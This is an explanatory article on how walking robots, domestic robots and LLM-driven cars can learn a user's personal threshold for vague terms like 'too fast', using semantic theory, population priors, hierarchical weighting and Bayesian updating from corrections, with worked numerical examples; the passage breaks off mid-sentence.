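# Learning an individual user's thresholds for vague terms through feedback and clarifying questions

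## What it means for a user to have a threshold

Vague terms, such as "fast", "close" and "gently", apply by degree and have no agreed cut-off. A robot or software assistant that acts on such a term needs a number, such as a speed in metres per second or a force in newtons, and the right number depends on who is speaking. A user's threshold is the value on a physical scale above which (or, for a term like "close", below which) that person applies the term in a given situation. Learning the threshold means estimating this value from what the person says and does.

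A walking-assistance robot is a motorised frame that rolls ahead while the user holds its handles. Suppose, for illustration, that an athlete and a frail elderly user each tell it "not too fast", but the athlete starts to object at 1.8 metres per second and the elderly user at 0.7. If the manufacturer caps the robot at 0.7, the athlete walks at well under half the pace he would accept. A cap of 1.8 pulls the elderly user forward at more than twice the speed she can tolerate. The midpoint, 1.25, is 0.55 metres per second too slow for the athlete and too fast for the elderly user by the same amount, but the athlete is only bored, while the elderly user may fall. Better statistics on walking speed would not solve this problem, because they would describe an average pedestrian and neither user is average.

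The athlete may call 1.6 metres per second fast and still enjoy it. "Too fast" begins where the speed is no longer acceptable to him, which is normally higher than where "fast" begins. A system that learns his threshold for "fast" and uses it as his threshold for "too fast" will limit him to a lower speed than he would accept.

### The threshold in semantics

Semanticists, who study how words contribute to the truth of sentences, associate each adjective of this kind with a scale: height for "tall", speed for "fast". Leffel, Xiang and Kennedy (2016), in *Imprecision is pragmatic*, state the usual account for "tall". "John is tall" is true if and only if John's height exceeds θ, a threshold for tallness that the context determines. The same form serves for speed:

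"*x* is fast" is true if and only if speed(*x*) > θ.

Speed(*x*) is a measurement, and two observers with a good speedometer will agree on it. θ is a free variable, so a listener has to infer its value from the situation, much as they infer whom "she" refers to. The scale for "fast" has no endpoint that could serve as the threshold. Adjectives such as "full" and "straight" have scales with an endpoint (a completely full glass cannot be any fuller), so a precise reading is available, even if speakers often use the words loosely.

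Égré (2026) explains in *Vagueness* how this openness affects what a listener learns. "Taller than 173 cm" eliminates every height below 173 cm, whereas "tall" eliminates none and only makes greater heights more probable. Similarly, "no more than 0.7 metres per second" gives a robot an exact limit, whereas "not too fast" makes high speeds less likely to be acceptable but leaves the exact limit open.

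Context sets θ partly through a comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker measures *x*. A building needs more height than a chair does to count as "tall". Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, give the example of 20 °C, which can count as warm for the weather in London and cold for the water in a bathtub. Listeners use such comparisons very quickly. In an eye-tracking experiment that Leffel and colleagues review, people who heard "touch the tall glass" looked at the correct glass sooner when the display also contained a short glass, and this advantage appeared before they could have used the noun. The short glass may give listeners something to measure "tall" against, or listeners may reason that a speaker would not have bothered to say "tall" if there were only one glass. Both explanations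 could be true.

For the walking robot, the comparison class for "fast" depends on the situation and the user. A speed that suits a level corridor may be too fast on a wet ramp. The elderly user may compare herself with other people her age, or with herself before her last fall. She therefore has a threshold for each situation, and one estimated in the corridor may be wrong for the ramp.

A user's threshold θ seems to depend on more than the distribution of speeds within the comparison class. If it depended only on that distribution, an engineer could measure how fast people of a certain age walk on ramps, compute θ and never ask the user for feedback. In *Comments on "Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention"*, Égré (2021) describes the strong thesis that every difference in threshold results from a difference in the statistical distribution of the items, and he gives reasons to doubt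 it. Whether a car is expensive depends on the speaker's budget as well as on what other cars cost. In one experiment, men and women used different thresholds for "tall", although they probably had much the same idea of how common each height is. Égré assumes this similarity, but the car example seems to me enough on its own to reject the strong thesis. The distribution could still be one influence on the threshold, in which case population data can narrow the range for a new user, and the rest has to come from the user.

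### Disagreement without error

In *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives*, Verheyen, Dewil and Égré (2018) asked men and women whether "tall" and "heavy" applied to human figures of varied measurements. Taller participants tended to require a greater height before they called a figure tall, and heavier ones a greater weight before they called a figure heavy. Verheyen and colleagues conclude that people tend to use themselves as a yardstick.

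Differences in how subjects perceived the figures are unlikely to explain the correlation that Verheyen and colleagues found, although people's own bodies do bias their estimates of other people's. In *Judgments of others' heights are biased toward the height of the perceiver*, Twedt, Crawford and Proffitt (2015) had participants estimate the heights of people who walked past, and the errors grew with the difference in height between participant and passer-by. *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (2020) reports that crowd workers' estimates of height and weight from images leaned towards a personal reference value, which correlated strongly with the worker's own height and weight. The subjects of Verheyen and colleagues could therefore have shared one threshold and seen the figures differently. But a tall observer whose estimates lean towards his own height will see most other people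 as taller than they are, and should call them tall sooner, whereas the taller subjects were less ready to call the figures tall. Misperception may still affect individual answers. A robot designer can leave the question open, since the controller only needs the physical speed at which this user objects, whether that speed depends on perception or word meaning.

This variation need not involve a mistake. When psychology undergraduates judge a woman of 1.75 m, the odds that they call her tall are about 65 to 35, and the minority has not overlooked any fact about her. Solt (2018) lists the exchange "Anna is tall!" and "No, she's not!" as a potentially faultless disagreement. One speaker is wrong if they disagree about Anna's height in centimetres, but if they agree on her height and differ only on whether to call her tall, it may be that neither is wrong. Philosophers use the term "permissible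 variation" when there are several equally competent ways of applying the same word.

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, cite two earlier studies that put a figure on such variation for nouns. Participants decided whether items belonged to categories such as sports or fish, and 17% of the answers in one study and 19% in the other departed from the majority's. The studies concentrated on common nouns, so the percentages say little about how far people diverge over speed. (The sixty students whom Verheyen, White and Égré themselves questioned twice, about a month apart, often contradicted their own earlier answers too.)

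Their work also distinguishes differences in threshold from differences in scale. Two people who both think that a sport requires physical effort may disagree over whether hiking is strenuous enough. They share a scale but draw the line at different places on it. A third person, who thinks that a sport requires competition, will count chess as a sport because they are using a different scale. Users can differ in the same way when they instruct a robot, since "gently" may mean little force to one user and a slow onset of force to another. If the system adjusts the peak force when the user is complaining about the onset, its estimate can keep changing indefinitely without satisfying the user. Threshold learning therefore depends on someone having picked the right scale, or on the system considering several.

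Johnson and colleagues provide the closest evidence for speed. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and tested four pairs of adjectives, including "slow" and "fast" for a cycling commute in London. In one task, each participant judged statements about 30 sampled speeds, centred on 15 miles per hour, as true or false. In another, participants placed the speeds on a slider between "slow" and "fast". They also stated the speed from which they would call the commute fast, and the equivalent speed for "slow". The researchers then built a predicted curve for each person. They drew a threshold at random from the range between the two stated values, inclusive, marked every speed as above or below it, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. For most participants, the predicted curve was close to the one fitted to their actual judgments.

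This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn thresholds simply by asking users, but Johnson and colleagues point out that their conclusions rest on descriptive statistics and visual inspection. The participants also read speeds off a screen in a familiar unit, whereas few people know their preferred walking speed in metres per second. A frail user may not know what 0.7 metres per second feels like until the robot moves.

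### Whether there is anything to learn

A sceptic can object that users have no precise thresholds to learn. There is arguably no precise height at which a man or woman becomes tall (Hampton, 2007, *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*). If "too fast" has no sharp cut-off either, a system that searches for the user's cut-off is searching for something that does not exist.

The ancient paradox of the heap gives the objection its force. Applied to the walking robot, it consists of three statements: three metres per second is too fast for the elderly user; if a speed is too fast for her, so is a speed one millimetre per second lower; and standing still is not too fast. Each looks true, but if we start from the first statement and apply the second three thousand times, we conclude that standing still is too fast, which contradicts the third. Some philosophers respond that a sharp boundary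 exists but that we don't know where it is. Égré notes that this view is controversial because it assumes there is a fact of the matter about whether someone is tall. Even if the view were correct, it would be little help to a robot designer, since the user wouldn't know where the boundary is either.

A more useful reply goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel, who argued in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". He proposed to represent vagueness with probabilities, and to replace the step at a fixed cut-off with a smooth S-shaped curve. A system needs no more than that. It has to know how likely this user is to object at each speed *v*, and a common form for the curve is

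P(user objects at *v*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*v* − θ))).

Here θ is the speed at which the user is as likely to object as not, and α sets how steeply the curve rises around it. Verheyen, White and Égré fit an S-shaped curve with these two parameters to their categorisation data. With θ at 0.7 metres per second and α at 20, the elderly user objects about 2% of the time at 0.5, 12% at 0.6, half the time at 0.7 and 88% at 0.8. The values near θ, where the same user answers inconsistently, form the borderline range. If that range includes every speed with a 10% to 90% chance of objection, hers runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.81.

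The curve also makes the paradox less puzzling. Changing the speed by one millimetre per second alters the chance of an objection by at most half a percentage point, so the second statement is very nearly right at every step, but the small changes add up over thousands of steps.

A smooth curve for a group does not imply a smooth curve for each member. Égré illustrates the S-shape for "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so that a man of 180 cm has an even chance of counting as tall and a man of 185 cm a chance of about 84%. A group whose members each had a sharp cut-off would produce the same curve if their cut-offs varied in that way. We therefore can't infer from the 65 to 35 split over the woman of 1.75 m how firmly any one undergraduate holds his or her view. The system has to learn a user's θ and α from that user's own answers.

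The reply also doesn't require people to have a threshold in their heads. In a competing psychological model, a person compares a case with a typical slow example and a typical fast one and picks the nearer. Johnson and colleagues tested both models and found that they predicted judgments about equally well, with the threshold model doing slightly better. Either mechanism produces a curve that a controller can use.

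The curve does not determine which speed to choose, and the 50% point is not necessarily the right one. A designer who will accept an objection one time in twenty has to run the elderly user's robot at about 0.55 metres per second, well below her θ of 0.7. The choice depends on how serious an objection is, which differs between a bored athlete and someone who may lose her balance.

### Comfort, safety and the user's say

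The user has authority over her comfort threshold but not over the safety limit. The comfort threshold is the point at which she objects, so if she finds 0.75 metres per second too fast, no engineer can correct her. The risk of injury sets the safety limit, which may depend, for example, on the distance the robot needs to stop before a staircase. She can be wrong about that distance, and her feeling at ease is no evidence that it is short enough. Her feedback therefore changes the estimate of her comfort threshold but not the safety limit.

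The lower of the two values limits the robot's speed. The elderly user will usually reach her comfort threshold first, but the athlete may reach the safety limit first. If his robot can stop safely only from speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, it stays at or below that speed however often he says "faster", and the controller has to enforce the limit separately from whatever the system learns. His complaint still indicates that his comfort threshold is above 1.5, but not how far above, because the robot never goes faster than that.

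Evidence about the comfort threshold comes from corrections and clarifying questions. A correction is feedback given after the system has acted, such as when the user says "too fast", pulls back on the handles or takes over the controls. It concerns a speed the user has just felt, which makes it hard to misunderstand, but she has to put up with the unwelcome speed first. The system asks a clarifying question to learn what the user means, usually before acting. This can spare her the bad experience, but it interrupts her, and her answer may concern a speed she has only imagined. Neither source reveals θ directly. If the elderly user objects at 0.8 metres per second, her threshold probably lies below that, but with the curve above she would also object about one time in eight at 0.6.

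## The first guess, before the user has given any feedback

The walking robot has to move at some speed when the elderly user first takes hold of the handles, before she has given any feedback. The designer therefore gives it a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of her threshold θ. The centre of the prior is the first guess at θ, and its width reflects how far θ may be from that guess. A cautious designer will start the robot somewhat below the centre. A poor centre does limited harm if the prior is wide, because her first answers will move the estimate, but a narrow prior in the wrong place can outweigh her answers for a long time.

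A designer can build the prior from measurements of other people, facts about the user, the way she uses the word elsewhere, her behaviour, or the number a language model produces when given the word.

### Walking speeds as population data

For a walking robot, the natural population data are the speeds at which people choose to walk. *Frailty Syndrome as a Transition from Compensation to Decompensation* collects typical averages from earlier studies: 1.20 to 1.40 metres per second for young adults, 1.00 to 1.25 for older adults who are not frail, and 0.50 to 0.97 for those who are. (Frailty is a loss of physical reserve that leaves an older person more vulnerable to falls and illness.)

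Walking speed varies more between individuals than between group averages. Western, Withall and colleagues (2025) analysed the usual walking speed of 1,110 people in the United Kingdom aged 65 or over with limited mobility in *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?* The mean was 0.77 metres per second and the standard deviation 0.19. In *Walking Speed Assessed by 4-Meter Walk Test*, a study of people aged 80 or over in Vietnam, the mean was 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.27. The choice of reference population matters too. An international meta-analysis had estimated average speeds of about 0.97 for men and 0.94 for women in their eighties. A robot that used those figures as its first guess would be nearly right for the average man in the Vietnamese sample, who walked at 0.93, but 0.16 too fast for the average woman.

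These numbers describe the pace people choose, not their thresholds for "too fast". Most people will tolerate a slightly faster pace before they object. How much faster probably differs from person to person, so thresholds should vary more widely than walking speeds do.

### How much weight the group gets

Statisticians combine group data with an individual's answers in a hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the upper level, each user's θ comes from a normal distribution for the group, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. At the lower level, the user's own reports scatter around her θ with standard deviation σ. A report here is a number, such as the robot's speed at the moment she says "no faster than this". If she gives *n* reports with average ȳ, the estimate of her threshold is

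estimate = *w* · ȳ + (1 − *w*) · μ, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*).

The weight *w* on her own reports is the population variance divided by the sum of the population variance and the variance of her average report. If users differ greatly, the group mean predicts any one user's threshold poorly, and *w* is close to 1. If they hardly differ, a noisy report from one user is more likely to reflect her error than a real difference from the group, so *w* is close to 0.

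Suppose reports have a standard deviation of 0.15 metres per second and thresholds in the group have a standard deviation of 0.30. A single report then gets a weight of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225), or 80%. If the designer instead enters 0.05 for the group, the same report gets a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0225), or 10%. The user would then have to give 36 reports for their combined weight to reach 80%, the weight of one report under the wider prior.

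A designer can easily get a figure as small as 0.05 by mistaking the uncertainty in an average for the spread between individuals. The Vietnamese study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.86 for its mean. That interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, and it narrows as they measure more people, but the spread between individuals, 0.27, does not. A robot built on this mistake will barely adjust to feedback from people over 80.

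### When age stands in for frailty

A narrow prior is most harmful when it is based on the wrong group. Suppose the designer knows only that the user is over 65. *Frailty prevalence and slow walking speed in persons age 65 and older* (Castell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2013) reports that studies put the prevalence of frailty in this age group between 3% and 37%, depending on age and sex. If one person in five is frail, and each group's average speed is the midpoint of its range above, the average walking speed for everyone over 65 is about 1.05 metres per second, which is faster than the entire frail range.

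Take 1.05 as the group mean μ, and let the elderly user report her true threshold of 0.7. The estimates then depend heavily on the standard deviation that the designer chose for the group:

| Group standard deviation (m/s) | Weight on one report | Estimate after one report | Weight on five reports | Estimate after five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.77 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.88 | 83% | 0.76 |
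| 0.05 | 10% | 1.02 | 36% | 0.93 |

With the narrowest prior, the robot's estimate after five accurate reports is still about a third above the speed at which she objects. The system also has no internal sign of the error. After one report, the estimate from the narrow prior has a standard deviation of about 0.05 but is more than 0.3 too high. The stereotype can also make the estimate too low for a fit user. If a fit woman of 82 has a threshold of 1.3 and the designer assigns her to a frail group with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, her first report raises the estimate only to 0.76.

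The British data suggest that asking about physical function would be more useful than asking about age. Western and colleagues found that walking speed had a correlation of −0.15 with age and 0.65 with a score for physical function, so age accounts for about 2% of the variance in speed and the function score for about 42%. People aged 65 to 74 averaged 0.81 metres per second and those over 85 averaged 0.73, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.18 or 0.19 within each age band. The difference by frailty was much larger, with an average of 0.66 for participants the researchers classed as frail and 0.87 for those they classed as pre-frail.

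The comparison overstates the value of the function score, since the timed walk is one of the tests that make up the score. It also understates the value of age, because the trials recruited only people with limited mobility. Western and colleagues cite an Irish sample in which walking speed fell steadily from 1.3 metres per second at age 60 to 0.73 at 89, and an estimate that 90% of people over 85 in the United Kingdom are frail. Age is therefore a useful clue when the designer knows nothing else about the user, but it adds little once the designer knows that the user has trouble walking.

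Even when a user's group label is correct, there is still much to learn about that user. The standard deviation within the frail and pre-frail groups was 0.15, which as a prior would give a single report only half the weight. In *Digital health technology combining wearable gait sensors and machine learning*, frail participants averaged about 0.96 metres per second and the others about 1.17, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.25. If speeds in both groups are roughly normal, about one non-frail person in five walks more slowly than the average frail person. When the designer cannot tell which group a user belongs to, a prior with two peaks, one for each group, represents that uncertainty better than a single narrow peak between them.

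### What exoskeleton users share

Some settings may vary little enough between users to justify a narrow prior. An early study of exoskeletons, powered frames that move the wearer's legs, suggests how to tell. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm called LineCoSpar to adjust six features of the gait, including step length and step height, for six able-bodied volunteers. Each volunteer tried 30 gaits, said whether each was better or worse than the one before, and could suggest changes.

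The preferred step lengths ran from about 8 to 18 centimetres, nearly the whole range the researchers allowed. Body height would have been a misleading guide, since the tallest volunteer, at 1.85 metres, ended up with the shortest steps and one of 1.66 metres ended up with the longest. Preferred step heights varied less, and all six lay in the lower two-fifths of the permitted range. These results suggest that a designer could make a fairly confident first guess about a new user's preferred step height, but only a very uncertain one about step length. However, there were only six volunteers, and the results for one are doubtful because that person preferred a random gait to the supposed favourite in three of four final comparisons.

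Tucker and colleagues also tested whether a common principle lay behind the choices. They used a formula that scores a gait by features such as the movement of the body's centre of mass and the placement of the foot. For each of the six volunteers, they fitted the formula to the other five and used it to predict that volunteer's choices, much as a population prior does for a new user. It predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the choices of five volunteers, but only 12.5% for the sixth, far below the 50% expected by chance. The sixth volunteer's choices all fitted a different rule, which favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot. They write that a preference for dynamic stability, where the walker relies on forward motion to stay upright, captures the other five, but that measure alone predicted only 50% of one volunteer's choices and 37.5% of another's.

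The average user's formula would thus have steered one person in six in the wrong direction. LineCoSpar avoided this risk by starting each volunteer from random gaits, so the study can't show how many trials a good prior would have saved.

### The user's own words

A system might learn about a user's threshold from how she uses the word in other conversations, much as people do with each other. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen (2020) showed participants videos of a speaker telling a child the chances of getting a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. When 60% of the gumballs had that colour, a cautious speaker said "you might get" one and a confident speaker said "you'll probably get" one. After 20 videos, participants expected the two speakers to use the words differently. The result held in a second experiment with 25 videos, where both speakers used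 each word equally often, so participants had learned more than which word a speaker preferred.

What participants learned about a speaker also affected how they understood that speaker. In a third experiment, participants heard "might" or "probably" and distributed coins over nine machines to indicate which one the speaker had probably seen. They inferred a higher share of the desired colour when the cautious speaker used these words than when the confident speaker did.

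Schuster and Degen explain this with a model much like the hierarchical one above. The listener starts with thresholds typical of the population, which the researchers estimated from 420 other participants, and revises them after each utterance. A version that never revised its thresholds gave the worst fit in every experiment. In the version that fit best overall, listeners also learned which words a speaker prefers to avoid. If someone dislikes saying "almost certainly", her "probably" may cover everything up to 100%. A polite user who dislikes complaining may say "a bit fast" at speeds where others would say "too fast", and a robot that doesn't account for her politeness will set her threshold too high.

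Each participant in these experiments heard only one speaker, so they might have adapted to the situation rather than the speaker. But an earlier study by the same researchers, *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, found that listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers. A robot that serves a whole household should likewise form separate expectations for each person.

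The method is harder to apply to speed. The gumball speakers were perfectly consistent, and every utterance came with a visible proportion. A robot that overhears "that bus is going fast" needs to know the speed of the bus, and even then the user is comparing the bus with other buses and has said "fast", not "too fast". Her remarks may show whether she tends to use strong words at low or high values, but the robot can't get a walking speed from them.

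### The user's own behaviour

Copying the user seems a safer choice. A car could measure how its owner drives and adopt the same following distances and cornering speeds. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove, and at a later session rode as passengers with four automated driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

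Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 chose a different style from their own on at least one task. Yet on each task at least 80% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs. Preferred style correlated with perceived own style at 0.86, but perceived own style correlated with actual own style at only 0.40. One student complained of a drive that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although the drive was the student's own.

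A user asked whether the car should drive as she does would therefore sincerely say yes, but quite often she would prefer a different style. Basu and colleagues connect the result with earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control, which would apply to someone holding on to a motorised frame. The evidence is limited because the simulator gave no sensation of motion, the students could choose among only four styles, and the main statistical test treated several choices by the same student as independent, which overstates the strength of evidence from only 15 people.

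Behaviour can still inform the prior if the designer allows for the difference between what users do and what they prefer. The robot could take the user's unaided walking speed, adjust it for the difference between walking and being pulled along, and widen the prior because that difference varies. A fixed adjustment would not work for cars, because when a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, the reverse of the overall pattern.

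### A language model's default number

A language model that interprets the user's instructions will produce a number even if the designer hasn't supplied a prior. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and came close to the human averages for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people.

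The average human answer for "possible", 37, would also be a poor first guess. Answers in the human studies cluster near zero and near fifty, so the average falls between two groups and describes few people. A language model that reproduced human averages perfectly would still misjudge many individual users.

When a model acts on a vague word, the choice of word can have little effect on what it does. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, requests such as one for architects to spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and recorded the share of time it allocated. Ten words of different strength produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "moderately" led to 45%. When the request also stated the current share, that share usually mattered more than the word. At a starting point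 of 75%, all ten words typically produced 80%. Tabach tested only one model and had no human answers for comparison, so people might blur some of these words too. He also didn't test a request without any such word, so 50% may simply be what the model allocates whenever someone asks for more.

A designer might try to improve the default by describing the user, for example as a frail woman of 82. Neither Petridis and colleagues nor Tabach gave the models such a description, so their results don't show how much it would change the numbers. Petridis and colleagues do cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, a bias much larger than in people. If a description of the user influences models in a similar way, "82" alone could lead them to confuse age with frailty again. A designer can check for this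 by varying the age and the description of her mobility separately.

The designer also has to find the width of the prior somewhere else. In Tabach's experiment, the model gave 50% for "slightly" in all 30 runs at its most deterministic setting. Petridis and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but made the models disagree more with one another. This consistency measures how predictable the model is, and users may differ widely over a word for which the model always gives the same number. If the designer used the spread of Tabach's 30 runs as the group's standard deviation, τ would be zero, and the formula would give no weight to anything the user said.

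## How a correction changes the number

Suppose the walking robot sets off at 0.6 metres per second and the elderly user says "too fast". Her threshold θ is probably below 0.6, but 0.55 and 0.3 would both fit her remark. θ could also be above 0.6, if that speed falls within her borderline range. The robot should slow down. Some systems do only that, but the robot should also revise its estimate of θ so that it doesn't set off too fast again tomorrow.

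### What each kind of correction reveals

A user who says "a bit slower" is asking for a speed slightly below 0.6. She may find 0.6 acceptable and merely prefer 0.55, in which case θ is above 0.6. "Too fast" means that 0.6 is unacceptable to her, but leaves open whether 0.5 would suit her. If the system translates both remarks into the same command to slow down, it loses this difference. It also has to guess how many metres per second "a bit" is, since that term is vague too.

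A manual adjustment gives the system a number. If the user turns a dial from 0.6 down to 0.5, the system learns that she chose 0.5 while feeling the effect of that speed. Like a freely chosen walking pace, the speed she chose is probably somewhat lower than θ. A user who has just been frightened may turn the dial lower than she needs to, and one who finds the dial awkward may stop as soon as the speed is bearable.

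A takeover, such as pulling back on the handles or seizing the steering wheel, shows that the user found something unacceptable but not what it was. A driver may take over because the car is too fast, too slow or too close to the lorry ahead, or because a child is about to step into the road. A system needs some other evidence that excessive speed was the reason before it lowers its estimate of θ.

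### Updating the estimate with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the response curve to convert a correction into new probabilities for θ. For each possible threshold, the system multiplies the prior probability by the chance that a user with that threshold would say "too fast" at the current speed *v*. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products:

P(θ | "too fast" at *v*) = P("too fast" at *v* | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P("too fast" at *v* | θ′) · P(θ′),

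where the sum runs over all possible thresholds θ′.

The rule follows from counting cases. Imagine 1,000 new users whose thresholds follow the prior, each walking at 0.6 metres per second. If 200 of them have a threshold of 0.4 and 88% of those 200 complain, they make 176 complaints. If the whole group makes 500 complaints, 35% of them come from users with a threshold of 0.4. So when a user complains, the probability that her threshold is 0.4 rises from 20% to 35%.

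Suppose θ in this example can be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 metres per second, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The response curve is the same S-shaped curve as before, with steepness α = 10.

When the robot moves at 0.6, a user whose threshold is 0.4 complains with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × 0.2)), or 0.881. Multiplying by the prior of 0.2 gives 0.176, and the five products add up to 0.5, so the posterior for a threshold of 0.4 is 0.176 / 0.5, or 0.352.

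| Possible threshold (m/s) | Prior | Chance of "too fast" at 0.6 | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The mean threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.46, and the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.17. Most of the change comes from the two highest thresholds, whose combined probability drops from 30% to about 5%. The probability that the user's threshold is 0.6 doesn't change, because a user with that threshold complains half the time, which is also the average for the whole group.

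How far a complaint of "too fast" moves the estimate depends on the speed that prompted it. At 1.0 metres per second, the system predicts that 92% of users would complain, so a complaint lowers the mean only from 0.60 to 0.57. At 0.2 metres per second, it predicts that 8% would complain, so a complaint lowers the mean from 0.60 to 0.30.

If the robot slows to the new mean of 0.46 metres per second, the posterior still gives a 49% chance that the user will find it too fast. If the robot instead slows to 0.4, the mean rises to 0.54 if she says that this is fine and falls to 0.34 if she says "too fast" again.

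The smooth curve keeps one atypical answer from permanently ruling out the user's true threshold. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would still complain at 0.6 about 12% of the time, and this complaint may have been one of those times. A sharp cut-off would have set the probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 to zero, and no later answer could have raised them, since zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The calculation also depends on how the system records the complaint. People take a moment to speak, so if the robot was already slowing down, the user may be objecting to its speed a second earlier, which was 0.7. Using 0.7 for *v* lowers the mean to 0.50 instead of 0.46. If she says "too fast, too fast" in one breath and the system counts two independent complaints at 0.6, the mean drops to 0.41, although the repetition adds no information.

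Silence is harder to interpret, because the user may object without saying so. Suppose she voices only half of her objections, whatever her threshold. This doesn't affect the estimate when she does say "too fast", because halving every value in the third column of the table also halves the sum, leaving each value's share of the sum unchanged. But if she says nothing at 0.6, the mean rises to 0.74 when the system treats her silence as approval, and only to 0.65 when it allows for unvoiced objections.

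The same rule works for other corrections, with different values in the third column. Suppose that users tend to set a dial 0.1 metres per second below their thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the user leaves the dial at 0.5, the posterior probability that the threshold is 0.6 is 88%, compared with 40% after "too fast". One dial setting can provide as much information as several complaints, if the designer is right about how people use the dial.

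### Changing what the word means

Robots and vehicles that respond to vague speech often work without explicit probabilities. An early example is MIRob, a domestic robot from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka. It accepts commands such as "move little forward" and "move far left", so it needs distances for "little" and "far". *Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions* (2017) explains why these distances can't be fixed. A person told to "move little forward" might move 1 to 1.5 metres when five metres from a wall, but only 20 to 30 centimetres when one metre from it. Both distances are 20% to 30% of the gap, so "little" is more like a proportion than a fixed distance.

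MIRob handles this with fuzzy logic, which lets the same free space count as partly medium and partly large. It first rates how well "small", "medium" and "large" each describe the space for a room of that size. Rules then combine these ratings with the word in the command to select a category of distance. MIRob converts that category into metres on a scale that depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path.

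The user can change that scale by pointing. If she points to a spot more than 1.5 times as far away as the obstacle, MIRob measures "far" against the next obstacle beyond it. If she points to a spot less than 0.75 times as far away, it uses a nearer object off to the side. Pointing helps with the current command, but this version of MIRob does not learn from what she says afterwards.

In *Enhancing User Satisfaction by Adapting Robot's Perception of Uncertain Information*, Muthugala and Jayasekara (2017) replaced the fixed module with fuzzy neural networks, which adapt the meanings of "far" and "little" to the surroundings and the user's feedback at the same time. Earlier robots had used such networks to learn from criticism, but *Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions* points out that they ignored the surroundings.

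In a fuzzy neural network, adjustable weights determine which distances count as "little" or "far", and training changes these weights. Suppose MIRob interprets "little" as 1.5 metres when it has five metres of free space, and the user objects that this was too far. Training can then reduce the distance for "little". Because the robot relates distances to the free space, it can also apply the correction in a smaller room. If it stored only "1.5 metres was too far", the correction would not help it choose a distance within a one-metre gap.

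A network of this kind normally stores a single value for each weight and doesn't record how certain that value is. The designer therefore has to decide how far one complaint should shift the weights. A large shift can let a single untypical answer undo a good setting, while a small one means a new user has to complain many times. Under Bayes' rule, the width of the prior determines the size of the shift.

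Muthugala and Jayasekara tested their method in a mock-up of a home and report that users became more satisfied with how the robot understood such words. Satisfaction is a reason to prefer the adaptive version, but it doesn't establish that the robot's distances were close to what users had in mind. An experiment with BRIDGE, a later robot system, gives a reason to distinguish satisfaction from accuracy.

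### Storing the comment itself

With a language model, a system can store the user's own words and interpret them later. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, Talk2Drive, installed in a Lexus equipped for automated driving. After the driver says "command", a speech recogniser transcribes the request and passes it to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 also receives the weather, traffic and speed limit in plain sentences, along with some worked examples and the driver's history. It replies with a short program that sets a target speed and two parameters for following the planned path.

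GPT-4 adjusts the settings, and conventional software does the driving. Before the car runs the program, software checks its format and blocks dangerous settings, such as a target above the speed limit. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM4AD* that a model that takes 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond is fast enough for "drive more conservatively" but not for emergency braking.

Learning starts when the driver says "evaluate" and comments on the drive. Talk2Drive stores the comment in the driver's personal profile, together with the original command and the program GPT-4 wrote for it. In one example, the driver said "I'm on my way to the urgent care" and later commented "A little bit too fast." The next time this driver gives a command, GPT-4 receives the record and an instruction to adjust its action to the feedback. No formula converts "a little bit" into kilometres per hour, so GPT-4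 has to choose a number.

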